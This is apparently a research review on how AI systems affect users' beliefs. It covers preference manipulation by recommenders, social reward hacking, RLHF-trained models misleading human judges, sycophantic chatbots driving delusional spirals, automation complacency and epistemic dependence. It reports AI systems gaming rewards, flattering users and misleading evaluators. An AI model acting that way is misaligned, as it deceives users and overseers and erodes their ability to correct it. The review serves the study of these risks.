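| Tastes used for scoring | Serve the old taste | Change the taste | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the person has on each day | 50 | 72 | Change |
| Those the person has at the end | 50 | 72 | Change |
| Those the person had at the start | 50 | 18 | Serve |
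| Those the person would have had without the assistant (assumed here to stay the same) | 50 | 18 | Serve |
| Today's only, with no thought for later days | 5 (day one) | 0 (day one) | Serve |

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the two rules that favour changing the taste. Some recommender systems learn to maximise clicks over time, and each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge a reply after reading it, when it has already affected them.

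How far ahead the system plans also matters. Over *H* days, serving the old taste earns 5*H* points and changing it earns 8(*H* − 1). Changing it therefore earns less over two days (8 points against 10) but more over three (16 against 15). Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified setting in which a person can switch once, irreversibly, from one reward function to another. If the average reward available after the switch exceeds the best available without it, causing the switch earns more over a long enough period. Training systems to plan only a short way ahead would remove this incentive but not others. For example, such a system would still choose clickbait, because clickbait earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

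Scoring everything by a person's original preferences can trap them in those preferences, though it may seem the safe option. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers record what a user, Charlie, approves of at the outset. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

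The numbers in the news example also fit a more appealing story. Suppose a music app spends a day teaching a pop fan to enjoy jazz. A day of jazz is worth 2 by the fan's old taste and 8 by the new one. Most people would be glad of the lesson and would count 72 as the right total. As Carroll and colleagues observe, changing the story can reverse our intuitions without changing the mathematics. We have to look at how the change came about to distinguish the jazz lesson from the outrage, for example whether the person knew what the system was doing and could have refused.

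Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, under which a system may influence people only if the result would be at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of preferences they could come to have. They worry that the rule will often forbid everything except doing nothing. In the news example it could also be too lax. If the person would otherwise have had no news, worth 0, the rule allows outrage, which scores 18 by the old taste and 72 by the new one. If the person would otherwise have read a newspaper worth 3 points a day by the old taste, the rule forbids outrage, because the newspaper would have scored 30 by that taste.

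Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is impractically cautious. Their examples are very simple and assume that the designer knows exactly what the person wants in every state of mind. Real developers have a harder task because they have to guess. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But their argument undermines the claim that alignment automatically takes care of users' beliefs, because a developer who wants an aligned system must first decide which changes in its users are acceptable.

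### Alignment within a relationship

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, want alignment research to address this question directly. They define socioaffective alignment as aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological life influence each other. They argue that, over a long relationship, a system can change both what a person wants and how that person judges what they get. It could therefore change both the goal it is supposed to serve and the feedback used to judge whether it has succeeded.

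Kirk and colleagues extend the established AI safety idea of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, a system uses social cues such as flattery to earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Kirk and colleagues think the problem may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against a deliberate manipulator.

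They also connect users' feelings to corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify a system or shut it down without resistance. Users of AI companions have reported heartbreak when a company changed its policy on sexual content, and grief when a service closed. A company whose customers feel this way may find it hard to withdraw a faulty model, even if the model does nothing to prevent it.

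Kirk and colleagues use a psychological theory to judge whether a relationship with an AI system is going well. According to the theory, people need competence, autonomy and connection with others. Each need raises a dilemma. Should a system satisfy users now or challenge them for their later benefit? How can people's choices remain their own when the system helps shape their preferences? How should AI companionship fit alongside human relationships? For the first dilemma, they suggest friction by design, which makes help slightly harder to get so that people keep their abilities. For instance, the manager's assistant could ask for a rough attempt before offering a draft.

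This makes the idea of aligning with a person's interests more specific. However, the argument is mainly conceptual, and much of its evidence about relationships comes from self-reports by users of companion apps. Kirk and colleagues note that most research on human-computer interaction has used single sessions, which cannot show how a relationship develops. They also acknowledge that it is still hard to tell legitimate changes in someone's preferences from undue influence.

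### Misled people as teachers and overseers

Alignment also depends on users' beliefs, because developers use people's judgments to train and test AI systems. If raters mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one, training rewards persuasion. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of one set of training data in which raters tended to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs. People who oversee a powerful system can also mistake persuasiveness for correctness when deciding whether to trust it with more responsibility, so the problem matters even to someone who cares only about keeping such systems under control.

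In an early experiment on the problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. For each task, they sampled 250 questions and collected judgments on the models' output from before and after training. The judges didn't know which version they were seeing and earned more for correct verdicts.

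After the models were trained, judges approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of their output, but the output was hardly more often correct. Wen and colleagues also measured how often judges accepted wrong output, which is the same as the over-reliance rate. For questions, this rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a task-specific reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests the judges ran. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and these misled people far less often.

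Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the original question-answering task, the reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward plausible arguments but couldn't check whether they were correct. The language model was given only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

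They reran only one of the three versions, and without human judges. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, the reward hacking did not return with the newer model, although accuracy stayed close to chance. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than the shortened passages. Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information by design, because real raters often can't check everything.

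The large increases that Wen and colleagues reported are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. At most, they suggest that training can make models more persuasive when nothing in the process distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products that companies trained on user feedback. They distinguish user feedback from feedback by paid annotators, whom a company can instruct to check facts.

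*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers evidence from another experiment with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training increased the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also made four kinds of misleading language more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. These results don't show how many readers believed what the model wrote.

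Errors could also build up as people and models learn from each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user keeps making new, noisy observations. The system learns from the users' beliefs and reports a combined estimate, which the users treat as independent evidence even though it partly reflects what they already believed. They therefore count some of their evidence twice, and the system learns from their inflated confidence in the next round.

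Suppose the system gives weight λ₁ to each user's belief, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the system's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1, and is certain to miss it if the product is greater than 1. New observations add evidence at a steady rate, but above this threshold the confidence that users and the system pass back and forth multiplies with every round, so the chance results of the first few observations come to outweigh all later evidence. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

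The model leaves out much that could break the loop, such as users checking facts elsewhere and AI systems acquiring abilities that don't come from human opinion. Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in records of real conversations with ChatGPT models. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in users' messages after the release of some new versions, though diversity rose in other cases. The hypothesis predicts such drops, but they might also have occurred because the new versions attracted different users or kinds of task.

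### Whether this needs a new remit

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that these are ordinary alignment problems. One would expect a model rewarded for approval instead of truth to flatter its users. Carroll and colleagues presented changing preferences as an alignment problem, and Kirk and colleagues say that their agenda complements existing work. Researchers in scalable oversight already study how to help people evaluate output they cannot easily check. On this view, "users' beliefs" would be a new name for work that alignment researchers already have good reason to do.

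Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, anticipate a version of this reply. In that version, someone who asks an AI system to cure cancer implicitly asks it not to take away people's control over their lives, so a system aligned with human intent would already protect that control. They answer that a system can also satisfy people's intentions by changing those intentions, even if it is truthful and never coerces anyone. They therefore want designers to make preserving human agency a separate goal, with at least as high a priority as satisfying intentions.

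Mitelut and colleagues' argument concerns superhuman AI. They explicitly set aside the problem of making today's language models truthful and helpful, so their argument applies to chatbots only by analogy. It also supports much of the sceptic's position, because giving a system an extra goal is still a way of aligning it. They therefore argue more for a different alignment target than for a separate field.

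Even if alignment could cover users' beliefs, alignment researchers may not be studying them. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on making AI behaviour socially desirable, drawn from a large archive of language technology research. They labelled each paper by the behaviour it aimed for, and the most common label was "underspecified". They also sorted the papers by topic into ten groups. The two groups on learning from and optimising for human preferences contained 75 papers in total. The group closest to this report's subject, with 17 papers, was about whether a model's statements are factual and consistent. None of the ten groups was about whether users rely on a model appropriately.

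The review covers one research community, and Dönmez and Falenska found its papers by searching for words such as "alignment" and "preferences". Specialists in human–computer interaction may study reliance without using those words. So the review doesn't show that the problem is neglected overall, but it counts against assuming that alignment researchers are already dealing with it.

Some dependence may also arise without any fault in an AI system's goals. Suppose the manager's employer stops offering training in difficult conversations because every manager now has an assistant, and doubles the number of staff each manager supervises. An assistant that acted only in this manager's considered interests might still write the drafts, since a manager who did without them would fall behind. Every other manager's assistant would do the same, and in time no manager at the company could do the job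 without one. The employer could prevent this by restoring the training or reducing the workload, but no single assistant could prevent it by serving its own user better.

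## Whether reliability already covers over-reliance

Another reason for leaving users' beliefs out of AI safety is that more accurate systems may solve the problem. Researchers usually measure over-reliance as accepting wrong answers, so users could not over-rely, in this sense, on a system that never gave one. Developers could then make their systems more accurate instead of studying users. This argument holds for perfect systems but is weaker for very good ones, because people tend to check a good system less and use it more, and they can draw false conclusions even from true statements.

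### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Safety engineers have long distinguished reliability from safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxic gas, and a machine that shuts down at the first sign of a fault may be unreliable but safe.

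One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during its descent, they produced false signals, as engineers had expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut off the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

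*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that employees can do their jobs reliably and still compromise safety, if the jobs serve some other goal. A chatbot and its user can fail together in a similar way. Suppose the chatbot that answered the headache patient met a specification of 99% accuracy. The patient might be sensible to trust it, but nothing would catch the 1% of answers that were wrong. By contrast, Dulac and colleagues explain that air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart so that they can correct an error before it causes harm.

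Leveson concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", though it could still help a great deal. Her conclusion also depends on how the system is specified. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. A defender of the reliability view could therefore write a stricter specification for chatbots that requires users to end up with true beliefs. Reliability would then cover over-reliance, but developers could no longer measure it by testing a model alone. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, models that did very well alone did much worse when people used them.

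### Why people check dependable machines less

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that companies install automatic equipment in factories and cockpits because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is working properly. Bainbridge argued that operators will not monitor such a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

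Researchers call this automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency therefore looks more like a way of rationing attention than laziness. A doctor with a full waiting room may check an answer less carefully than someone with nothing else to do.

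The half-hour limit does not carry over directly to chatbots, because Bainbridge's operators watched a continuous process, whereas chatbot users read separate answers to questions they chose to ask. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a chatbot's wrong answers usually read much like its right ones, so in this respect its users have the harder job. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey of the public, found that some users check only results that look suspicious. That habit misses errors that don't look suspicious, which may make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

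### Counting the errors that get through

An invented example shows how far accuracy can make up for less checking. People put 1,000 questions to a system that is wrong 10% of the time. They check half the answers, chosen at random, and a check always exposes an error. On average, 50 of the 100 wrong answers go unnoticed. The developer then cuts the error rate to 1%, and users, who now rarely find anything wrong, check only 2% of answers. Of the 10 wrong answers, an average of 9.8 go unnoticed. If people also ask the better system ten times as many questions, that rises to 98.

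| | Questions | Wrong answers | Share checked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Better system | 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 9.8 |
| Better system, ten times the use | 10,000 | 100 | 2% | 98 |

The drop from 50 to 9.8 supports much of the reliability view. Although users have almost stopped checking, each answer is about five times less likely to mislead them. If they stopped checking altogether, only 10 errors would get through. In general, if a share *e* of answers is wrong and users check a share *c*, the errors that get through make up a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all answers. For the older system this was 5%, so any new system that is wrong less than 5% of the time lets fewer errors through, even if users check nothing. But if the error rate fell only to 6% and users stopped checking, 60 errors would get through instead of 50.

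Careful users gain less from the better system. Professionals who checked 90% of the older system's answers would have let only 10 errors through. If they came to trust the better system and checked only 2% of its answers, they would still let 9.8 through.

Meanwhile, the over-reliance rate, the share of wrong answers that users accept, rises from 50% to 98%. The number of errors usually matters more for harm, but the rate becomes important if the system gets worse. If an update or a new kind of question pushed the error rate back up to 10%, users who check only 2% of answers would accept 98 errors in 1,000 answers, nearly twice as many as at the start. They would also be slow to notice the decline, because they would find an error only about once in 500 answers. They found one about once in 20 answers with the older system and about once in 5,000 with the better one.

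The better system can make more errors in total, 98 in the table's last row, without doing more harm. Ten times the use also brings 9,900 right answers, and people might otherwise have guessed or asked someone less accurate. More use does harm overall only if people bring the system questions they would have handled better another way. Still, a hospital that treats people who followed bad advice must plan for the total number of errors.

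The example also assumes that checking an answer always reveals its errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting how much AI output people have to review, cites evidence that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. Errors are rare in a very accurate system's answers, so its users may miss a larger share of them than users of a less accurate system would, even in the answers they check.

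### When checking less is sensible

Users may have good reasons to check less. Suppose each minute of checking halves the chance that an answer contains an undetected error, and an undetected error takes 150 minutes to fix. If the system is wrong 8% of the time, the first minute of checking cuts the risk from 8% to 4%, which saves 6 minutes on average. The second and third minutes save 3 and 1.5 minutes. A fourth would save only 0.75 minutes, less than the minute it takes, so a sensible user stops after three minutes with a 1% risk remaining.

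If the developer cuts the error rate to 2%, the same user checks for one minute and stops, again leaving an error rate of 1%. The more accurate system saves the user two minutes per answer, but just as many errors get through. Greater accuracy means fewer errors get through only once the system's error rate falls below about 1%, where checking is no longer worth the user's time.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) also assumes that checking has diminishing returns, and tests the idea on an AI model that reviewed AI-written drafts about company accounts. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. In another test, the experimenters told it that the error rate was 3% when it was 30%, and it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft. These results are not direct evidence about people, but they show that a checker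 can do less because of what it believes about a source, even without getting bored or tired.

If errors affect only the user, it seems harsh to call them over-reliant for stopping when more checking isn't worth the effort. But when a doctor checks an AI's output, an error could harm the patient, so the doctor may stop too early from the patient's point of view. An employer could pay for more careful checking, but *Flow-by-Flow* cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

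AI could also do the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this may become tempting because AI output can grow with computing power while human oversight cannot. But if the checking system has the same weaknesses as the one that wrote the answer, both will tend to make the same mistakes. Undetected errors could then increase even if the share of work that has officially passed a check holds steady.

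### Calibration debt and the ability to correct errors

Kasneci and Kasneci worry about what they call calibration debt, the gap between how much people rely on a system and their independent grounds for relying on it. It grows when people accept quick, fluent answers instead of checking them. Each satisfying answer makes the user a little more reliant but gives little evidence that the reliance is justified, because the user rarely learns whether the answer was right. Serious failures may be too rare to correct the user's confidence.

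The earlier example shows how little evidence a user may have. Someone who checks 20 answers out of 1,000, from a system that is wrong 1% of the time, has an 82% chance of finding no errors. But if the system were wrong 10% of the time, they would still have about a 12% chance of finding none. The user therefore can't rule out, from those checks alone, an error rate ten times the true one. Published tests on similar questions could supply the missing evidence, so whether a person who checks little has a calibration debt depends on whether somebody else has checked.

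Kasneci and Kasneci's main reply to the reliability view is that some failures "degrade correction", meaning they weaken the people and institutions that would otherwise catch later errors. One example is what they call fictional human oversight, in which an organisation keeps a human reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority to disagree with the system. If such a reviewer approves nearly everything, it could mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading. To tell which, Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewer catches. Organisations would have to do this sparingly, since Bainbridge warned that operators will not trust a system with an artificially raised failure rate.

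They would judge a system by whether its errors stay "visible, contestable, containable, and recoverable", which greater accuracy alone does not ensure. Their perspective piece gives organisations a reason to look for these failures and some ways to do so, but it presents no new data, and they say they are not estimating how common the failures are.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) models a related worry about professionals who need to be able to work without the AI, and who keep that skill by working on cases where the AI fails. Let π be the share of cases on which the AI fails, φ the speed at which people learn from those cases, and γ the speed at which an unused skill fades. To keep their skill constant, people have to work on a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases. If φ is ten times γ, this share is 50% when the AI fails on 10% of cases and 91% when it fails on 1%. So as the AI improves, people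 have to do more of the work themselves to stay in practice. Bainbridge similarly concluded in 1983 that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers that checking a correct answer might build skill. If it built as much skill as dealing with a failure, the required share would not depend on the AI's accuracy, and with the same numbers it would be only 9%.

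### A model of users who watch one another

People also learn how much to check from those around them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who each face a task at each of 100 steps. A user can solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. The answer earns 1 point if it is right, ½ if partly right and 0 if wrong, and the AI is right less often on harder tasks.

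Users compare their options using what they currently believe about the AI. Suppose a user thinks it is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and a partly right answer earns half a point. Accepting its answer is then worth 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 points. If checking would fix half of the partly right answers and three in ten of the wrong ones, it is worth 0.8 + 0.075 + 0.03 = 0.905 points, a gain of 0.055. With Biswas's default settings, checking a task of medium difficulty takes 0.1 points of effort, so accepting the answer unchecked looks better. Users don't always choose what looks best, but they are about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option that looks 0.1 points better than another.

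Users revise their beliefs about an AI after each task. Checking an answer shows them whether the AI was right and has a large effect on their trust. Accepting an answer unchecked gives them weaker evidence, which tends to make the AI seem more reliable than it is. A user who stops checking is therefore less likely to discover that stopping was a mistake.

Biswas first ran the model with users who learned only from their own experience. Biswas measured over-reliance as the average number of points users lost per task by accepting flawed answers unchecked, and regret as how far users' choices fell short of those of someone who knew the true odds.

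| AI and tasks | Over-reliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI, easy tasks | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Good AI, hard tasks | 0.119 | 0.441 |
| Poor AI, easy tasks | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Poor AI, hard tasks | 0.280 | 0.167 |

On hard tasks, users over-relied much less on the good AI than on the poor one, as the reliability view predicts. Biswas gives more weight to regret, because accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong may still have been the user's best bet. Regret was highest with the good AI on hard tasks, which Biswas attributes to users deferring to the AI even when their own judgment was right.

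The regret of 0.441 is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Accuracy in that condition was 0.843, so better choices could have added at most 0.157. Wasted effort would have to account for the remaining 0.284 or more, which seems too much for users who mostly accepted answers unchecked. The claim that good AI can increase regret therefore needs checking.

The model's result about social influence is more convincing. Biswas let users see what their neighbours did, and accepting answers unchecked became more attractive as more neighbours did it, by up to *s* points if all of them did. With poor AI and hard tasks, raising *s* from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of answers that users checked from 29% to 0.2% and raised over-reliance from 0.30 to 0.52, although the AI was no less accurate. In a simplified version of the model, a population can switch suddenly from checking answers to accepting them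 unchecked if the social pressure is strong enough. In the full simulation the change was gradual, which Biswas thinks would be harder to notice in practice.

Biswas also tested remedies on a population in which users checked only 4% of the time. Making other people's checking visible raised the rate to 100%, while reducing the effort of checking by three-quarters raised it only to 12%. The comparison favours visibility because the model gave users whose neighbours all checked a full point for checking too, as much as for a right answer. Smaller bonuses were only partly effective. In Biswas's sensitivity analysis, under the same conditions, the effort of checking affected over-reliance more than any other setting did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also cites a study in which people engaged more when checking took less effort. It would therefore be premature to conclude from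 Biswas's model that making answers easier to check achieves little.

### A model of a truthful chatbot that misleads

In Biswas's model, users come to harm only when the AI's answers are flawed. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead a perfectly rational user, and whether it could do so using only true statements. They use "delusional spiralling" to mean becoming dangerously confident in an outlandish belief over a long conversation with a chatbot, as some users have.

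The model's imaginary user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user starts out thinking each equally likely, and the true answer is that they are safe. In each round of conversation, the user voices one of the two opinions at random, with a probability that matches their current belief, so someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and mentions one. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic in that round and gives whatever reply best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, making up evidence if necessary. Otherwise it is impartial, and it picks one piece of evidence at random and reports it accurately.

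The user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence. Evidence that vaccines are dangerous is 1.5 times as likely to appear if they are dangerous (60% against 40%), so each such message multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. After hearing 12 more messages for danger than for safety, the user puts the odds of danger at about 130 to 1, or more than 99%. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π.

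The first case was a naive user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial. When the chatbot was impartial, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They became significantly more common even when it was sycophantic only 10% of the time, and happened in half of all conversations when it was always sycophantic. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one at every level. Inaccuracy was therefore part of the problem, and sycophancy made it worse.

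Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true statements. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with sycophancy, because the chatbot could choose which truth to mention. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot replies with evidence of danger 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant does so 64% of the time, because it gives evidence of safety only when both pieces of evidence point to safety, which happens 36% of the time. With these settings, the replies of a chatbot that is always sycophantic will on average strengthen the false belief of a user who is more than about 71% sure of it, and weaken that of a less confident user.

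This is a serious problem for the view that accuracy is enough, because the chatbot would get full marks on a test that checked each of its statements separately. A defender of that view could reply that a reliable chatbot must also give a fair selection of the evidence. That is a reasonable requirement, but to test it, developers would have to compare what the chatbot tells people who hold opposite opinions.

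Warning the user helped, but not completely. Chandra and colleagues modelled an informed user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. Catastrophic spirals were much rarer, but still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 10% and 50%. At higher levels, the flattery was so obvious that the user learned to discount it. Informed users did worse with the truthful sycophant than with the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

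If a user begins with even odds and correctly understands how such chatbots behave, at most about one conversation in 99 can end in a catastrophic spiral, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible. (This follows from Ville's inequality, which limits how often a gambler in a fair game can multiply a stake 99-fold.) Even a small risk could affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

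The model's most dramatic results come from the naive user, who is "ideal" only in reasoning perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. This user never corrects that assumption, even after a hundred rounds of agreement. Neither kind of user has any other source of information, such as a doctor or a newspaper. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later model of the same problem, strong enough outside evidence can reverse a false belief.

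### From a possible harm to a common one

The truthful sycophant refutes the general claim that accurate systems cannot mislead their users, because one coherent counterexample is enough. Biswas's simulation shows how over-reliance could spread through a population while the AI stays the same. But Biswas didn't fit the model to data, and Chandra and colleagues say they set their parameters arbitrarily, to values that seemed plausible. We therefore can't use either model to estimate how many real users come to harm.

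To estimate how often a mechanism occurs in practice, researchers would need measurements of people. Biswas suggests recording how often workers check AI output on each task, how much this depends on what they see colleagues do, and how their trust changes after they check an answer or accept it unchecked. For the model of spiralling, researchers would also need to know how often chatbots select evidence to suit the user, and how often users who are becoming convinced of something false hear from anyone else.

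## Whether dependence is a harm and preventing it is paternalism

Researchers can measure how often people accept a chatbot's claims without checking them, but measurement can't determine whether doing so is bad, or whether it is right for a company or government to try to stop it. Philosophers were debating both questions decades before ChatGPT appeared, under the names epistemic dependence and epistemic paternalism.

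### Why people have to rely on experts

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) lists beliefs that Hardwig held without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that a worn carburettor was making the car stall. With enough time and training, a person could perhaps gather the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but nobody could do it for all of them. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who asked the right people.

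Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are about the expert's training and inquiries, not the claim itself, and the layperson may not even be able to understand the expert's evidence. Scientists are in the same position, and Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group knows in such cases.

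Hardwig even says that patients should not diagnose themselves after reading up on the problem. But a layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, or who is lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly. Hardwig also holds that a chain of people trusting one another must end with someone who has the evidence, and asking a second expert about the first only makes the chain longer.

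Chatbots raise doubts on both counts. The company behind a chatbot may profit when users come back, which gives it a reason to please them. And although a chatbot may repeat a medical guideline from its training text that researchers based on evidence, it may also invent a plausible dose that nobody has evidence for, and the two replies can look the same to the user. Hardwig's argument therefore shows that depending on others is not bad in itself, but it justifies depending on a chatbot only when the user has good reason, such as published test results, to think the answer rests on somebody's evidence.

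### Pritchard's argument that generative AI is untrustworthy

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that nobody can come to know something simply by trusting a generative AI system, even one that is nearly always right. Pritchard distinguishes trusting a person from trusting an object. When people inform us, we trust them to tell us what they believe. If a creationist taught evolution well only because the job required it, her pupils could rely on her lessons but would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe them. Pritchard thinks a chatbot has no beliefs to report because it doesn't understand its own output, so it is a mistake to trust one as we trust a person. Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers disagree about whether such systems understand anything.

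Pritchard thinks that trusting an object to do its job requires safety in a technical sense unrelated to injury. An outcome is safe in this sense if it could not easily have failed to happen. A parachute with a design flaw might open 99% of the time but come close to failing on every jump. It is reliable, but nobody should trust it. Similarly, someone who concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right but doesn't know it, because they would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. They would know if they had read the result in a careful newspaper.

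Pritchard thinks chatbots are like the parachute. They are usually right because they were trained to imitate what well-informed people say, but they can make up facts and sources, and they usually withdraw a fabrication as soon as the user objects. Pritchard takes this as a sign of indifference to the truth, which differs from both an expert's honest mistake and a liar's deceit. On this account, the headache patient who happened to get good advice had a true belief but not knowledge. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they check what it tells them, and that future systems might be trustworthy.

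This explains well what the lucky patient lacked, but it is a poor guide to which systems do the most harm. Suppose a lottery has one winning ticket in 10 million, and a newspaper gives one reader in 100,000 the wrong result. People who conclude from the odds that they have lost are then wrong a hundred times less often than people who rely on the newspaper, yet on Pritchard's account only the newspaper's readers can know that they have lost. Anyone trying to prevent harm would want to know how often each method fails and how much harm the failures do.

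Pritchard also treats generative AI as a single source, although a chatbot may be much more likely to invent a legal citation than to get the capital of France wrong. Part of Pritchard's evidence that generative AI is fragile is that tiny changes to an image can make a system misdescribe it, but the source cited for this is from 2019, before today's chatbots existed.

### A defence of deferring to AI

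Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should defer to some AI systems, within limits. Lange adopts a definition of an epistemic authority as a source that is in a much better position than you on some subject, that is able and prepared to help you, and that you correctly recognise as such. A system that reads medical scans might qualify without having any beliefs. Freiman, in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, likewise traces the refusal to count a machine's statements as testimony to human-centred assumptions in philosophers' theories. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues instead that no AI system can have genuine expertise, and that high accuracy does not oblige people to rely on a system.

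Preemptionism is the view that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. Its appeal is clear when an AI system is more accurate than the person using it. Suppose a system makes the right yes-or-no diagnosis from 95 scans out of 100, a doctor gets 80 right, and their errors are independent. On average they disagree on 23 scans, and the system is right on 19 of those. If the doctor always defers, 95 diagnoses are right. If the doctor settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the average falls to 87.5.

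But the doctor may know something the system doesn't, such as that the patient once had surgery. If the doctor overrides the system only five times and is right in three of those cases, the total rises to 96. Lange therefore rejects preemptionism and treats a system's output as one strong reason among others. Users should defer by default, but hold back in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
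- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider.

Lange argues that this approach also helps experts keep their skills, because they still have to think about each case. Lange admits that the approach is demanding.

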